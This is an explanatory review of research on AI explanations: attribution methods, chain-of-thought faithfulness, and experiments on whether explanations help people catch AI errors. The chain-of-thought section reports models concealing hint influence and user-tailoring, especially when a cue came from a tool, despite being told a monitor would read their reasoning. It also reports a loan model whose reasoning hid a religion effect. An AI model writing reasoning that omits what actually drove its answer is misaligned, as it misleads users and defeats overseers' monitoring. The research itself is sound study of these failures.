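The task is to predict how the model would respond to nearby changes, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the score. Any rule for answering "raise" or "lower" from the contributions has some chance of being right on the "raise" model it handles worst, and some chance of being right on the "lower" model it handles worst. By the theorem, these two chances add up to at most 1, which is the total a coin flip achieves.

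The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary around the applicant's value, and some of the comparison group must lie outside the range of changes being considered. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to take the relevant shapes near the applicant and to bend elsewhere. Neural networks are generally flexible enough, but linear models aren't, so the theorem doesn't apply to the original loan formula. In that formula, dividing an input's contribution by the applicant's distance from the average gives the exact weight: −4.5 ÷ 1.5 = −3.

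A small example shows what goes wrong with flexible models. Models A and B score people on income alone, and each model's score follows straight lines between the points below.

| Income | £20,000 | £40,000 | £60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's score | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Model B's score | 7 | 6 | 3 |

The comparison group is one person earning £20,000 and another earning £60,000, and their average score is 5 under both models. An applicant earning £40,000 scores 6 under both, so her income contributes +1. Yet earning a little more would raise her score under A and lower it under B. B would be a strange way to decide on loans, but it is consistent with the +1, because that number depends on how the model scores people whose incomes are far from hers.

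The theorem concerns the worst case, and explanation methods might do better on real models. Jacovi and Goldberg had already objected to using counterexamples to prove a method unfaithful, because every explanation simplifies and so will fail in some case. They wanted researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. Bilodeau and colleagues partly did this by training neural networks on standard datasets. They found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at identifying which direction to change an input and at identifying whether the input mattered locally. Simpler methods, including LIME, could do better on tabular data. On images every method was about as good as guessing, though the team tested single pixels, which few users care about.

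*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reaches a more pessimistic result for simpler models, where a single group of correlated inputs is enough to make ordinary attribution fail. It proposes giving the whole group one score. For the bank, a joint score for postcode and missed payments might be accurate, but it would hide how much each contributed, which matters to someone looking for discrimination.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a cruder method, which is to change the input and rerun the model many times. If an officer sets a Northside applicant's missed payments to zero and the score stays at 2, the officer knows that this change alone doesn't affect the applicant's score. No list of contributions could guarantee that. This is a good argument for at least one kind of interactivity, letting users change the inputs and see the result.

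### The reasoning that language models write

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this text accurately records how the model reached its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). The chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

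Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers, and found 10,276 cases where a hint had changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. The rate was 35.5% when the hint was that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, and 79.4% when the hint supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key.

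These percentages depend heavily on how each test was designed and scored. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's test, 74.8% in Young's, and 59% in Chua and Evans's *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). Young used blunter hints than Anthropic and a broader standard for acknowledgement. Scoring alone can change the result. In Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that nobody has a record of the model's underlying reasoning, so there is no true figure to compare these with. Comparisons within one test are safer. In Chua and Evans's test, a DeepSeek model without reasoning training described the hint's influence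 only 7% of the time, compared with 59% for R1, so the training seems to have helped a lot.

Someone who reads only the final answer would usually miss signs of the hint. Using a rough keyword search, Young found them in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, with clues to the user's leanings. Some clues were in the user's message, and others came from a software tool, for instance in a batch of emails. Among answers that matched the user's leaning, all 15 models were less likely to record in their reasoning a decision to tailor the answer when the clue came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The models also recorded this decision less often when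 they had to infer the leaning than when the clue stated it. Telling them that a monitoring system would review their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between clues from the user and clues from a tool.

Gema and colleagues then had another AI, GPT-5.6-Luna, try to spot the tailored answers. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Letting it read the chain of thought as well as the question and answer barely helped, improving its score by less than 0.02.

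A model can follow a hint without doing any reasoning, so these tests may understate how faithful chains of thought are on harder problems. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cite evidence that the text tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the task. Their own experiments show that it can still be hard to tell from the text which steps matter. They restarted a model 50 times from each step of its reasoning and recorded how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two steps looked almost identical, each suggesting that there might be an earlier mistake, but one made no difference while the other raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Capable language models picked out the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of what was possible. People may be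 worse at this. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked readers which step had influenced a later one, and they were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Language models have their own version of the postcode problem. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on loans, job interviews and university places, and edited the applications to see what changed the decisions. In one pair of loan applications with identical finances, a sentence about the applicant's religion reversed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model's explanation for the rejection was that the debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable problem, and its explanation for the approval was that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Across 2,500 applications,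 members of minority religions were 3.7 percentage points more likely to get the loan, and the reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. A loan officer reading one file at a time could not detect this bias, because any single reversal could be chance.

### What incorrect explanations do to people

In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) had 136 people identify birds in photographs. Participants named the species, saw an AI's answer with an explanation, and then answered again. The explanation was either a short description of the bird or three photographs of similar birds. Each person saw twelve birds, three for each combination of a right or wrong AI answer and a correct or incorrect explanation.

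When the photographs were incorrect, non-experts switched to the AI's right answers 26 percentage points less often, and their final accuracy was 37%, compared with 49% when the photographs were correct. Incorrect written descriptions lowered accuracy less, from 49% to 43%. Surprisingly, incorrect photographs helped experts keep an initially right answer when the AI was wrong. They did so 57% of the time with incorrect photographs and 29% with correct ones.

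The reason is that Spitzer and colleagues counted an explanation as incorrect if it didn't match the species the AI had named, whether or not it was faithful to the model. In one case the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, and the "incorrect" photographs all showed Tennessee warblers. The mismatch may well have faithfully reflected the model's confusion between the two species, and it pointed to the right answer. When the AI named the wrong species, three photographs matching its answer made the mistake look convincing.

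The study is therefore better evidence about explanations that clash with the AI's answer than about unfaithful ones. A clash makes people doubt the AI, which helps when the AI is wrong and does harm when it is right. The Northside explanation doesn't raise that doubt, because two missed payments are consistent with a refusal. Incorrect explanations may also have effects beyond a single decision. Spitzer, Holstein and Morrison (2025) found that they harmed people's reasoning and their knowledge of how to do the task.

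### Checking an answer and auditing a model

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly led to its output. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is right and random punctuation when the output is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights because they would be less inclined to believe an output supposedly based on punctuation, but the highlights don't describe the model's process. A developer who could build this system could more usefully have it label outputs that are probably wrong. Conversely, a printout of every multiplication in a neural network would be perfectly faithful but useless to a loan officer.

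Whether faithfulness matters depends on what the person wants to know. Someone checking an answer wants to know whether this output is right. If a language model writes a mathematical proof and a reader confirms every step, the theorem is true, however the model came up with it. Someone auditing a model wants to know how it will behave in other cases, such as whether it penalises Northside or whether correcting a file will change the score. An unfaithful explanation doesn't help with that, and it is dangerous if it is plausible.

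The first premise is therefore unnecessary only when the explanation contains enough to settle the answer, as a proof does. Explanations of loan decisions rarely do. Claude Sonnet 4 read the debt-to-income ratio in two reasonable ways that led to opposite decisions. An officer who finds an explanation sensible still doesn't know whether the software would have argued the opposite for someone else with the same finances. To find out, she has to audit the model, most safely by editing the application and running it again. Arcuschin and colleagues did this and found an effect of religion that the written reasoning mostly left out.

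## Do explanations help people tell right outputs from wrong ones?

However accurately the explanations describe the software, the second premise holds only if a loan officer can see a difference between the explanations for wrong refusals and those for right ones.

Researchers usually test whether explanations help by comparing three groups of people who do the same task, such as judging whether hotel reviews are genuine. The first group works alone, the second sees an AI's answers, and the third sees the answers with explanations. The experimenters know the right answers and make sure the AI gets some cases wrong. Comparing the first two groups shows how the AI's answers affect performance, and comparing the last two shows what the explanations add. Without the second group, researchers can't separate these effects, because people who see answers with explanations may do better than people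 working alone only because the answers are good.

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) framed the question for much of the later work. Earlier experiments had found that explanations helped, but only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the person alone and the person and AI together. In that situation, anything that makes people defer to the AI raises their accuracy, even if they understand nothing. Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as their participants, so that each could correct some of the other's mistakes. People did better when they saw the AI's answers, but adding explanations didn't improve their accuracy further, because the explanations also led them to accept more wrong answers.

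### A gain of about one percentage point

Haag (2026) pooled 33 experiments from 27 articles in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. The analysis includes only experiments that used classification tasks with right and wrong answers and assigned each participant to a single condition. It excludes experiments in which people had to predict the model's answer instead of the correct one.

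Haag expressed each effect in standard deviations, dividing the difference between two groups' average accuracy by the spread of accuracy among individuals. People with explained AI were more accurate than people working alone by 0.52 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76). They were more accurate than people who saw the same kind of AI without explanations by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16).

To turn these figures into percentage points, we have to assume how much accuracy varies between people. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the earlier experiment on explained advice, individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 points. On that assumption, 0.09 is worth about 1 point (0.09 × 11.5), with an interval from 0.1 to 1.8 points. An officer who handles 100 applications would get about one more right. The figure would be larger for a task on which people differ more, but even a standard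 deviation of 20 points would give only 1.8 points.

| Comparison in Haag's analysis | Standard deviations | Percentage points, if the spread is 11.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no AI | 0.52 | 6.0 |
| Explained AI against unexplained AI, all experiments | 0.09 | 1.0 |
| – low risk of bias | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| – some concerns | 0.11 | 1.3 |
| – high risk of bias | 0.28 | 3.2 |

The last three rows give reason to doubt even the one point. Haag rated every experiment on a standard checklist for randomised trials, which covers things like how researchers assigned people to groups, whether they dropped participants afterwards, and whether they could have picked which results to report. He rated 17 as low risk, 12 as raising some concerns and 4 as high risk. The benefit of explanations was indistinguishable from zero in the low-risk experiments and grew as the methods got worse. Four high-risk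 experiments are not many, but leaving them out lowers the overall figure to 0.07, with an interval that includes zero (−0.01 to 0.15).

The small average doesn't seem to come from large benefits in some settings cancelling large harms in others. Five of the 68 comparisons between AI with and without explanations accounted for most of the variation in results, and removing them left the average effect almost unchanged, at 0.10.

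The type of explanation made no significant difference. The estimated effect was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so there are too few experiments to rank the three. Haag suspects that how well an explanation fits the task matters more than its type. This is plausible, but his analysis didn't test it.

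Haag measured accuracy, which is only indirect evidence of whether explanations help people tell right outputs from wrong ones. People can become more accurate just by accepting more outputs from an AI that is usually right. The loan officer described earlier gained a point of accuracy this way, while the share of AI errors she caught fell by half. So Haag's 0.09 doesn't show that anyone got better at spotting errors.

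In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and compared people working with AI to whichever of the two did better alone. On average the combination did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39), and whether the AI provided an explanation made no significant difference. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed greater gains.

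This is compatible with Haag's 0.52. Someone who gets 60% right alone, and 70% with an AI that gets 80% alone, gains 10 percentage points from the AI but still does worse than the AI would by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues found that pairs beat their better member when the person was the stronger one and fell short when the AI was. If people could reliably tell which outputs were wrong, pairs wouldn't fall short of a stronger AI, because people would leave its right answers alone and fix the rest.

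### When a language model argues the case

Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments all date from before July 2023, and most of the explanations in Haag's were lists of important features, highlighted words or examples of similar cases. Language models can now write a paragraph arguing for an answer, which is easier to read than a bar chart of feature contributions but may be more convincing than it should be.

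In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o's predictions were right between two thirds and three quarters of the time. Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers expected participants' accuracy to fall as the explanations got more persuasive.

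Accuracy barely changed, but people followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The mildly persuasive explanations had a similar but weaker effect, and the extreme ones had less effect, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off.

It is odd for people to follow a fairly accurate AI more often without becoming more accurate themselves. If the AI is right 70% of the time and people accept 5 more of every 100 outputs, whether or not those outputs are right, they gain 3.5 correct decisions and lose 1.5, so accuracy should rise by 2 points. For accuracy to stay flat, acceptance of wrong predictions has to rise more than twice as fast as acceptance of right ones. Marusich and colleagues analyzed right and wrong predictions separately and found that wrong ones accounted for much of the increase in acceptance. They had not planned this analysis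 in advance, so it needs repeating, and noise could have hidden a one- or two-point rise in accuracy. But their participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, which should have made them warier of the AI's mistakes.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found a milder version of the same result. Its 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right on 12 of the 16 listings each person saw. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, which accounts for the rise in the combined reliance score mentioned earlier, but hardly changed how often people overrode wrong advice. Sensitivity (d′), the signal detection measure of how well people told right advice from wrong, was poor both without explanations (about 0.27) and with them (about 0.35). The researchers found no evidence that explanations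 affected people's responses to right and wrong advice differently. Each person saw only four pieces of wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a modest change in either direction.

The researchers suggest that the explanations described how the system had reached its verdict without adding any evidence about the car. Another part of their experiment supports this idea. Half the participants also saw two separate verdicts from GPT-5.1 on each car, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the specifications. When these verdicts agreed, people who saw them overrode 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% for people who didn't. But the researchers had chosen the listings so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. People apparently treated the two verdicts as independent evidence, even though both came from the same model.

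### Moles, melanomas and X-ray cases

The trade-off is easier to see in medicine, where accepting a wrong output can be fatal. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training whether photographs of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI classified 10 of them correctly. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the AI's answer and confidence either alone or with a heat map, similar photographs or an explanation from a language model.

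| Change in accuracy with the AI's help, in percentage points | Answer alone | Answer with language-model explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | +8.6 | +13.4 |
| When the AI was wrong | −14.6 | −21.1 |
| Overall | +4.8 | +7.7 |

The results for heat maps and similar photographs fell in between in every row. The explanations raised people's accuracy by a further 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 points when it was wrong. They raised overall accuracy only because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the gain would disappear once the AI's accuracy fell to about 58%, since 0.58 × 4.8 is roughly 0.42 × 6.5. Even with this AI, the explanations would do net harm if accepting a wrong answer were more than about 3.7 times as bad as rejecting a right one. That threshold doesn't seem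 high when the error might be a missed melanoma.

Few of the explanations contained made-up symptoms. In one case the classifier mistook an atypical but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the language model's explanation noted that the mole's two halves didn't match, which is a real warning sign of melanoma. A reader could check the explanation against the photograph, find it accurate, and become more confident in the wrong answer. A heavily qualified explanation might have been safer, but the language model had to justify a conclusion the classifier had already reached.

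Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming the disease from a photograph. Without AI, the doctors' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, and AI help added 21.5 points. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), the bare answer improved accuracy by 25.8 points and the answer with a language-model explanation by 17.7, a difference that could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues emphasise that the doctors, unlike the public, benefited whether or not the AI was right. But the two groups did different tasks, so we can't attribute the contrast to medical training alone. Like the public, though, the doctors did worse on the AI's mistakes when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

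A trial with radiologists appears more favorable to explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three forms: a standard answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the standard answer (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors.

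The study's own data on errors don't give much support to the idea that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists notice GPT-4's mistakes. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the standard answer. If the reasoning had helped them notice errors, they should have followed the wrong diagnoses clearly less often when they saw it.

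Part of the 7.2 points came from better advice rather than the longer explanation. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised its diagnostic accuracy from 75% to 80%, or one extra case out of 20. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this statistically. It no longer had a significant effect when they kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, though this also removed many of the cases where help could have mattered. The trial is good evidence for asking a language model to reason before it answers, but weak evidence that radiologists can use the reasoning to catch mistakes.

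The list of five diagnoses did worst, although it most resembles how doctors are taught to think. Radiologists who saw it followed GPT-4's first choice in 63% to 80% of the cases where that choice was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five feels complete, so doctors stop looking for other diagnoses. GPT-4 also made different mistakes in this format, and some of them may have been harder to spot.

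### Where explanations did expose errors

The clearest success comes from an experiment on logic questions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) divided 80 students into groups of 20 and gave each student ten questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. They picked questions so that ChatGPT-5 was right on six and wrong on four. They counted an error as recovered only if the student replaced the AI's wrong answer with the right one, which is harder than just rejecting it.

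| What students saw | Accepted right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With an explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more right answers and also recovered from more wrong ones. Greater willingness to accept answers can't explain both changes, so these students were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They were also the only group whose accuracy exceeded the AI's own 60%. Their improvement in accuracy was much larger than any of Haag's averages. The evidence on error recovery is slightly weaker, because Cohen and colleagues report the same test result for recovery and for accuracy, and one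 of the two may be a mistake. Students recovered from 22 of 80 wrong answers without the explanations and 38 of 80 with them, which is still less than half.

The same team found no similar effect with visual puzzles, in which people work out the pattern in a grid of shapes and choose the missing piece. In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of it. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer, but the explanation didn't improve it further (48.8%). Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

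A second puzzle experiment had 100 students in five groups. Those who saw a language model's explanations recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, and those who saw its probabilities for each option recovered from 37.5%. In an earlier version of the paper, Cohen, Feng and Bloch called this kind of result a "Persuasion Paradox" and wrote that explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from errors. The current version drops that claim and reports that the groups' recovery rates didn't differ significantly (p = 0.055). The softer wording fits the data better, since each group had only 20 students, who saw four wrong answers each. The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI systems, so one group may have faced more tempting mistakes.

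Explanations worked for logic questions but failed for visual puzzles. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because a written argument suits a written question, while someone solving a puzzle has to translate the words back into shapes. This sounds right, but the AI systems and the quality of the explanations also differed, so the experiments can't show whether it is the reason.

Another possible reason is that people can check some explanations more fully than others. A logic question contains all the relevant facts, so a student who reads an argument about it can check whether the conclusion follows. People looking at a photograph of a mole can confirm that it is asymmetrical, but they can't tell from the photograph how often asymmetrical moles are harmless. The loan officer is somewhere in between. She can look up the missed payments that an explanation cites, but not whether people with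 two missed payments usually repay.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this view. The researchers first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Participants looked for sources and became suspicious when an answer contradicted itself. In an experiment that followed, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a made-up AI called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it linked to sources.

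Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though the increase was smaller than with explanations. A link to a source lets readers compare the AI's argument with something outside it. Kim and colleagues caution that real AI systems often provide sources that are inaccurate or don't support the answer, so links would be less useful where nobody has vetted them.

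Some explanations also contradicted themselves, and people relied less on wrong answers when this happened than when the explanation was consistent or there was no explanation. This fits the second premise, since the explanation for a wrong answer looked wrong. However, only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. The researchers also used naturally occurring contradictions instead of adding them at random, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. Relying on contradictions is also a poor long-term plan, because readers will get fewer warnings if language models contradict themselves less often but are still sometimes wrong.

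Kim and colleagues also found that people were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question when Theta gave an explanation or sources. Explanations can therefore discourage questions that might have uncovered a mistake.

### What the participants didn't know

The experiments may be unfair to their participants. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can't blame poor decisions on bias unless participants had the information a perfectly rational person would need to find the best decision. They reviewed 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find biased behaviour. Only 10 gave participants enough information in even one condition.

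In a hypothetical case, a loan officer on her first day accepts 16 of the software's 20 wrong outputs. Nobody has told her how often the software is wrong, or whether a bad loan is worse for the bank than a lost customer. A perfectly rational person in her position might have accepted the same 16, because she had no way to work out when an override was worth the risk. An auditor might still call this overreliance and recommend training against automation bias.

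The objection weakens some of the conclusions above. People judging used cars treated agreement between two verdicts as a good sign when it was uninformative, but nobody had told them this, and they never found out whether their decisions were right. Their guess was reasonable, because outside the laboratory two assessments that agree are usually better evidence than one. The researchers had built a set of listings in which that guess was false. The experiment shows that displaying agreement can mislead people, but it doesn't show that they reasoned badly.

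The objection is much weaker against comparisons of AI with and without explanations. Experimenters assign people to the two groups at random, and both groups usually lack the same information. If the group with explanations catches no more errors, then the explanations didn't help people in that situation, whether or not anyone was biased. Hullman and colleagues criticise a claim about why people make mistakes, and Haag's 0.09 doesn't depend on any such claim. Missing information also can't be the only reason explanations don't help, since Marusich and colleagues told participants the right answer after each decision and the explanations still didn't make them more accurate.

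The objection leaves open whether explanations would help better-informed people. An officer who knows nothing about the software's weaknesses may see nothing unusual in an explanation that reads "low income in March and April". But the bank might have told her that the software is right about only 65% of self-employed applicants, mostly because it mistakes irregular earnings for low ones. If she then saw the same explanation on a self-employed builder's file, she would know to look at the rest of the year.

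## Effort, checking and feedback

The third premise is that the person uses the explanation. This can fail even when the explanation is accurate and contains a real clue. An officer may know that the software misreads irregular earnings and see "low income in March and April" on a builder's file, but checking still means opening a year of bank statements and adding them up while dozens of other files wait. Many researchers have blamed such failures on mental shortcuts or misplaced trust. Others think people skip checks that take more effort than they seem to be worth. If so, designers could get people to check more by making checks easier.

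### A maze and a risk score

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. Verifiability here is the degree to which an explanation lets the person check an answer with less effort than working it out alone.

Fok and Weld's clearest example is a maze. An AI reports that the maze has a route from the entrance to the exit, and draws it. Finding a route through a large maze means trying one corridor after another, but tracing a drawn route is quick. If it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the AI is right, however it found the route. Fok and Weld compare this to the NP-complete problems of computer science, which probably take exponentially long to solve, although anyone with a proposed solution can check it quickly.

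The check can confirm the AI's answer but can't rule it out. If the line crosses a wall, there may still be another route, so the person has to solve the maze themselves. The check's usefulness also depends on the question. If the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest, a route to one of them is little help, because the other two may be closer. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest routes to all three exits would make the explanation useful again.

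The bank's risk score is at the other extreme. Confirming the missed payments behind the −4.5 doesn't verify the refusal, partly because the file doesn't show whether the applicant would repay the loan. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. The AI gives the same advice about both, so it must be wrong about one, and no explanation based on the applications could show which.

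Explanations that look alike can differ in how easily they let a reader check the AI's answer. If someone asks where Einstein was born and the AI highlights a sentence from a trusted source saying he was born in Ulm, the reader can check the answer from that sentence alone. If the AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights some praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest of the review, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

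Verifiable explanations can make even a bad AI useful. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI identifies only 10% of images correctly, but its explanations always let people tell when it is right. Someone who gets 80% right alone can accept the AI's correct answers and do the rest herself. She then gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% right, assuming that the AI is no more accurate on images she finds easy than on those she finds hard. If the explanations only made her more willing to accept the AI's answers, her accuracy would fall towards 10%.

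To test the theory, Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of these, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. There was no such gain in 21 of the other 24. The remaining three showed a gain, but people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

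This split is suspiciously clean, because the results were already public when Fok and Weld classified them, and they had to judge whether each explanation "enables verification". They put written arguments about logic questions in the unverifiable group, yet in Cohen and colleagues' later experiment, explanations of this kind helped students correct the AI's mistakes. Someone applying the theory to a new task would need to measure verifiability before knowing whether the explanations worked. One option is to time people checking answers with and without the explanations.

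### When a check is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a theory of when people bother to check. They propose that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right, and accept the AI's answer when the effort doesn't seem worthwhile. In a simple version, a check is worth making when

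chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × cost of the error > cost of the check

For example, fully checking a loan file might take 12 minutes and catch half of the errors the software makes. If the software is wrong in 20 cases out of 100, checking all 100 files takes 20 hours and catches 10 errors, or two hours per error. An explanation that cut each check to 3 minutes without making it less reliable would reduce this to half an hour per error.

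Improving the software, by contrast, gives people less reason to check it, even if its remaining errors are just as serious. If it is wrong in only 2 cases out of 100, the full checks take 20 hours, on average, to reveal one error. The effort of checking and the losses from errors may also fall on different people. The bank bears most of the loss from a bad decision, while the officer stays late to check, so she may reasonably skip checks that the bank would want her to make.

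Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Most participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In some conditions the AI also highlighted its route, which passed through a wall whenever its answer was wrong.

In the first experiment, the researchers varied the size of the maze. On the small mazes, which people could easily solve alone, highlighting the route didn't change how often they accepted wrong answers. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall. The researchers had expected an improvement on the medium mazes too, but didn't find one.

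In the second experiment, a new group saw the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") next to the maze, which took more work to follow than the highlighting. On medium and large mazes, these people accepted more wrong answers than those who saw the highlighted route, and about as many as those who saw no explanation. This is some of the best evidence that effort matters, because the two explanations conveyed the same kind of information. It would be stronger if the researchers had assigned people to the two forms at random, but they reused the highlighting group from the first experiment and recruited the other group afterwards.

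They also tried making mistakes impossible to miss, by colouring the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the people who saw this accepted a wrong answer, but there were only 15 of them, and each would have seen about three wrong answers. This version shows that people will reject an answer they know is wrong, but it isn't much of a model for real explanations, because a program that can detect the illegal step could just withhold the answer.

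In the fourth experiment, 114 people solved half of their mazes for a bonus of one cent per correct answer and half for fifty cents. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was higher. Highlighting the route helped again, this time in a comparison between newly recruited groups. The fifth experiment measured how much money people thought the explanations were worth. People valued explanations more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to follow.

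These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people accept whatever a machine tells them, but explanations could still easily fail in practice. The mazes were designed so that every wrong answer came with a visibly broken route, which meant the second premise always held. When the AI mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, its explanation described a real asymmetry and gave no visible sign of the error, so making it easier to read would only help people reach the wrong conclusion faster.

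### Putting the evidence within reach

Fact-checking is closer to real work than maze-solving is, and people can check a claim against documents. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, including one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

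One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. All three groups could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on, without leaving the page.

People used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. If choosing more research counts as an override, their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.0, compared with about 0.3 in the used-car experiment. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, and asking for more research is an easy choice when nobody has to do the research. But these participants could clearly tell many of the wrong verdicts from the right ones.

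The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the verdicts, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. Participants said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that evidence is central to how people evaluate an AI's answers. Explanations added little for people who could already read the evidence, but every group had the documents, so the experiment couldn't measure how many mistakes the evidence prevented.

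The most useful finding may be that 64% of the 208 participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, where checking a source meant following a link to another website, people clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. This gap fits the cost-benefit account, but it could also have other causes. Fact-checking may have seemed more serious than answering trivia, and many of the explanations referred directly to the documents.

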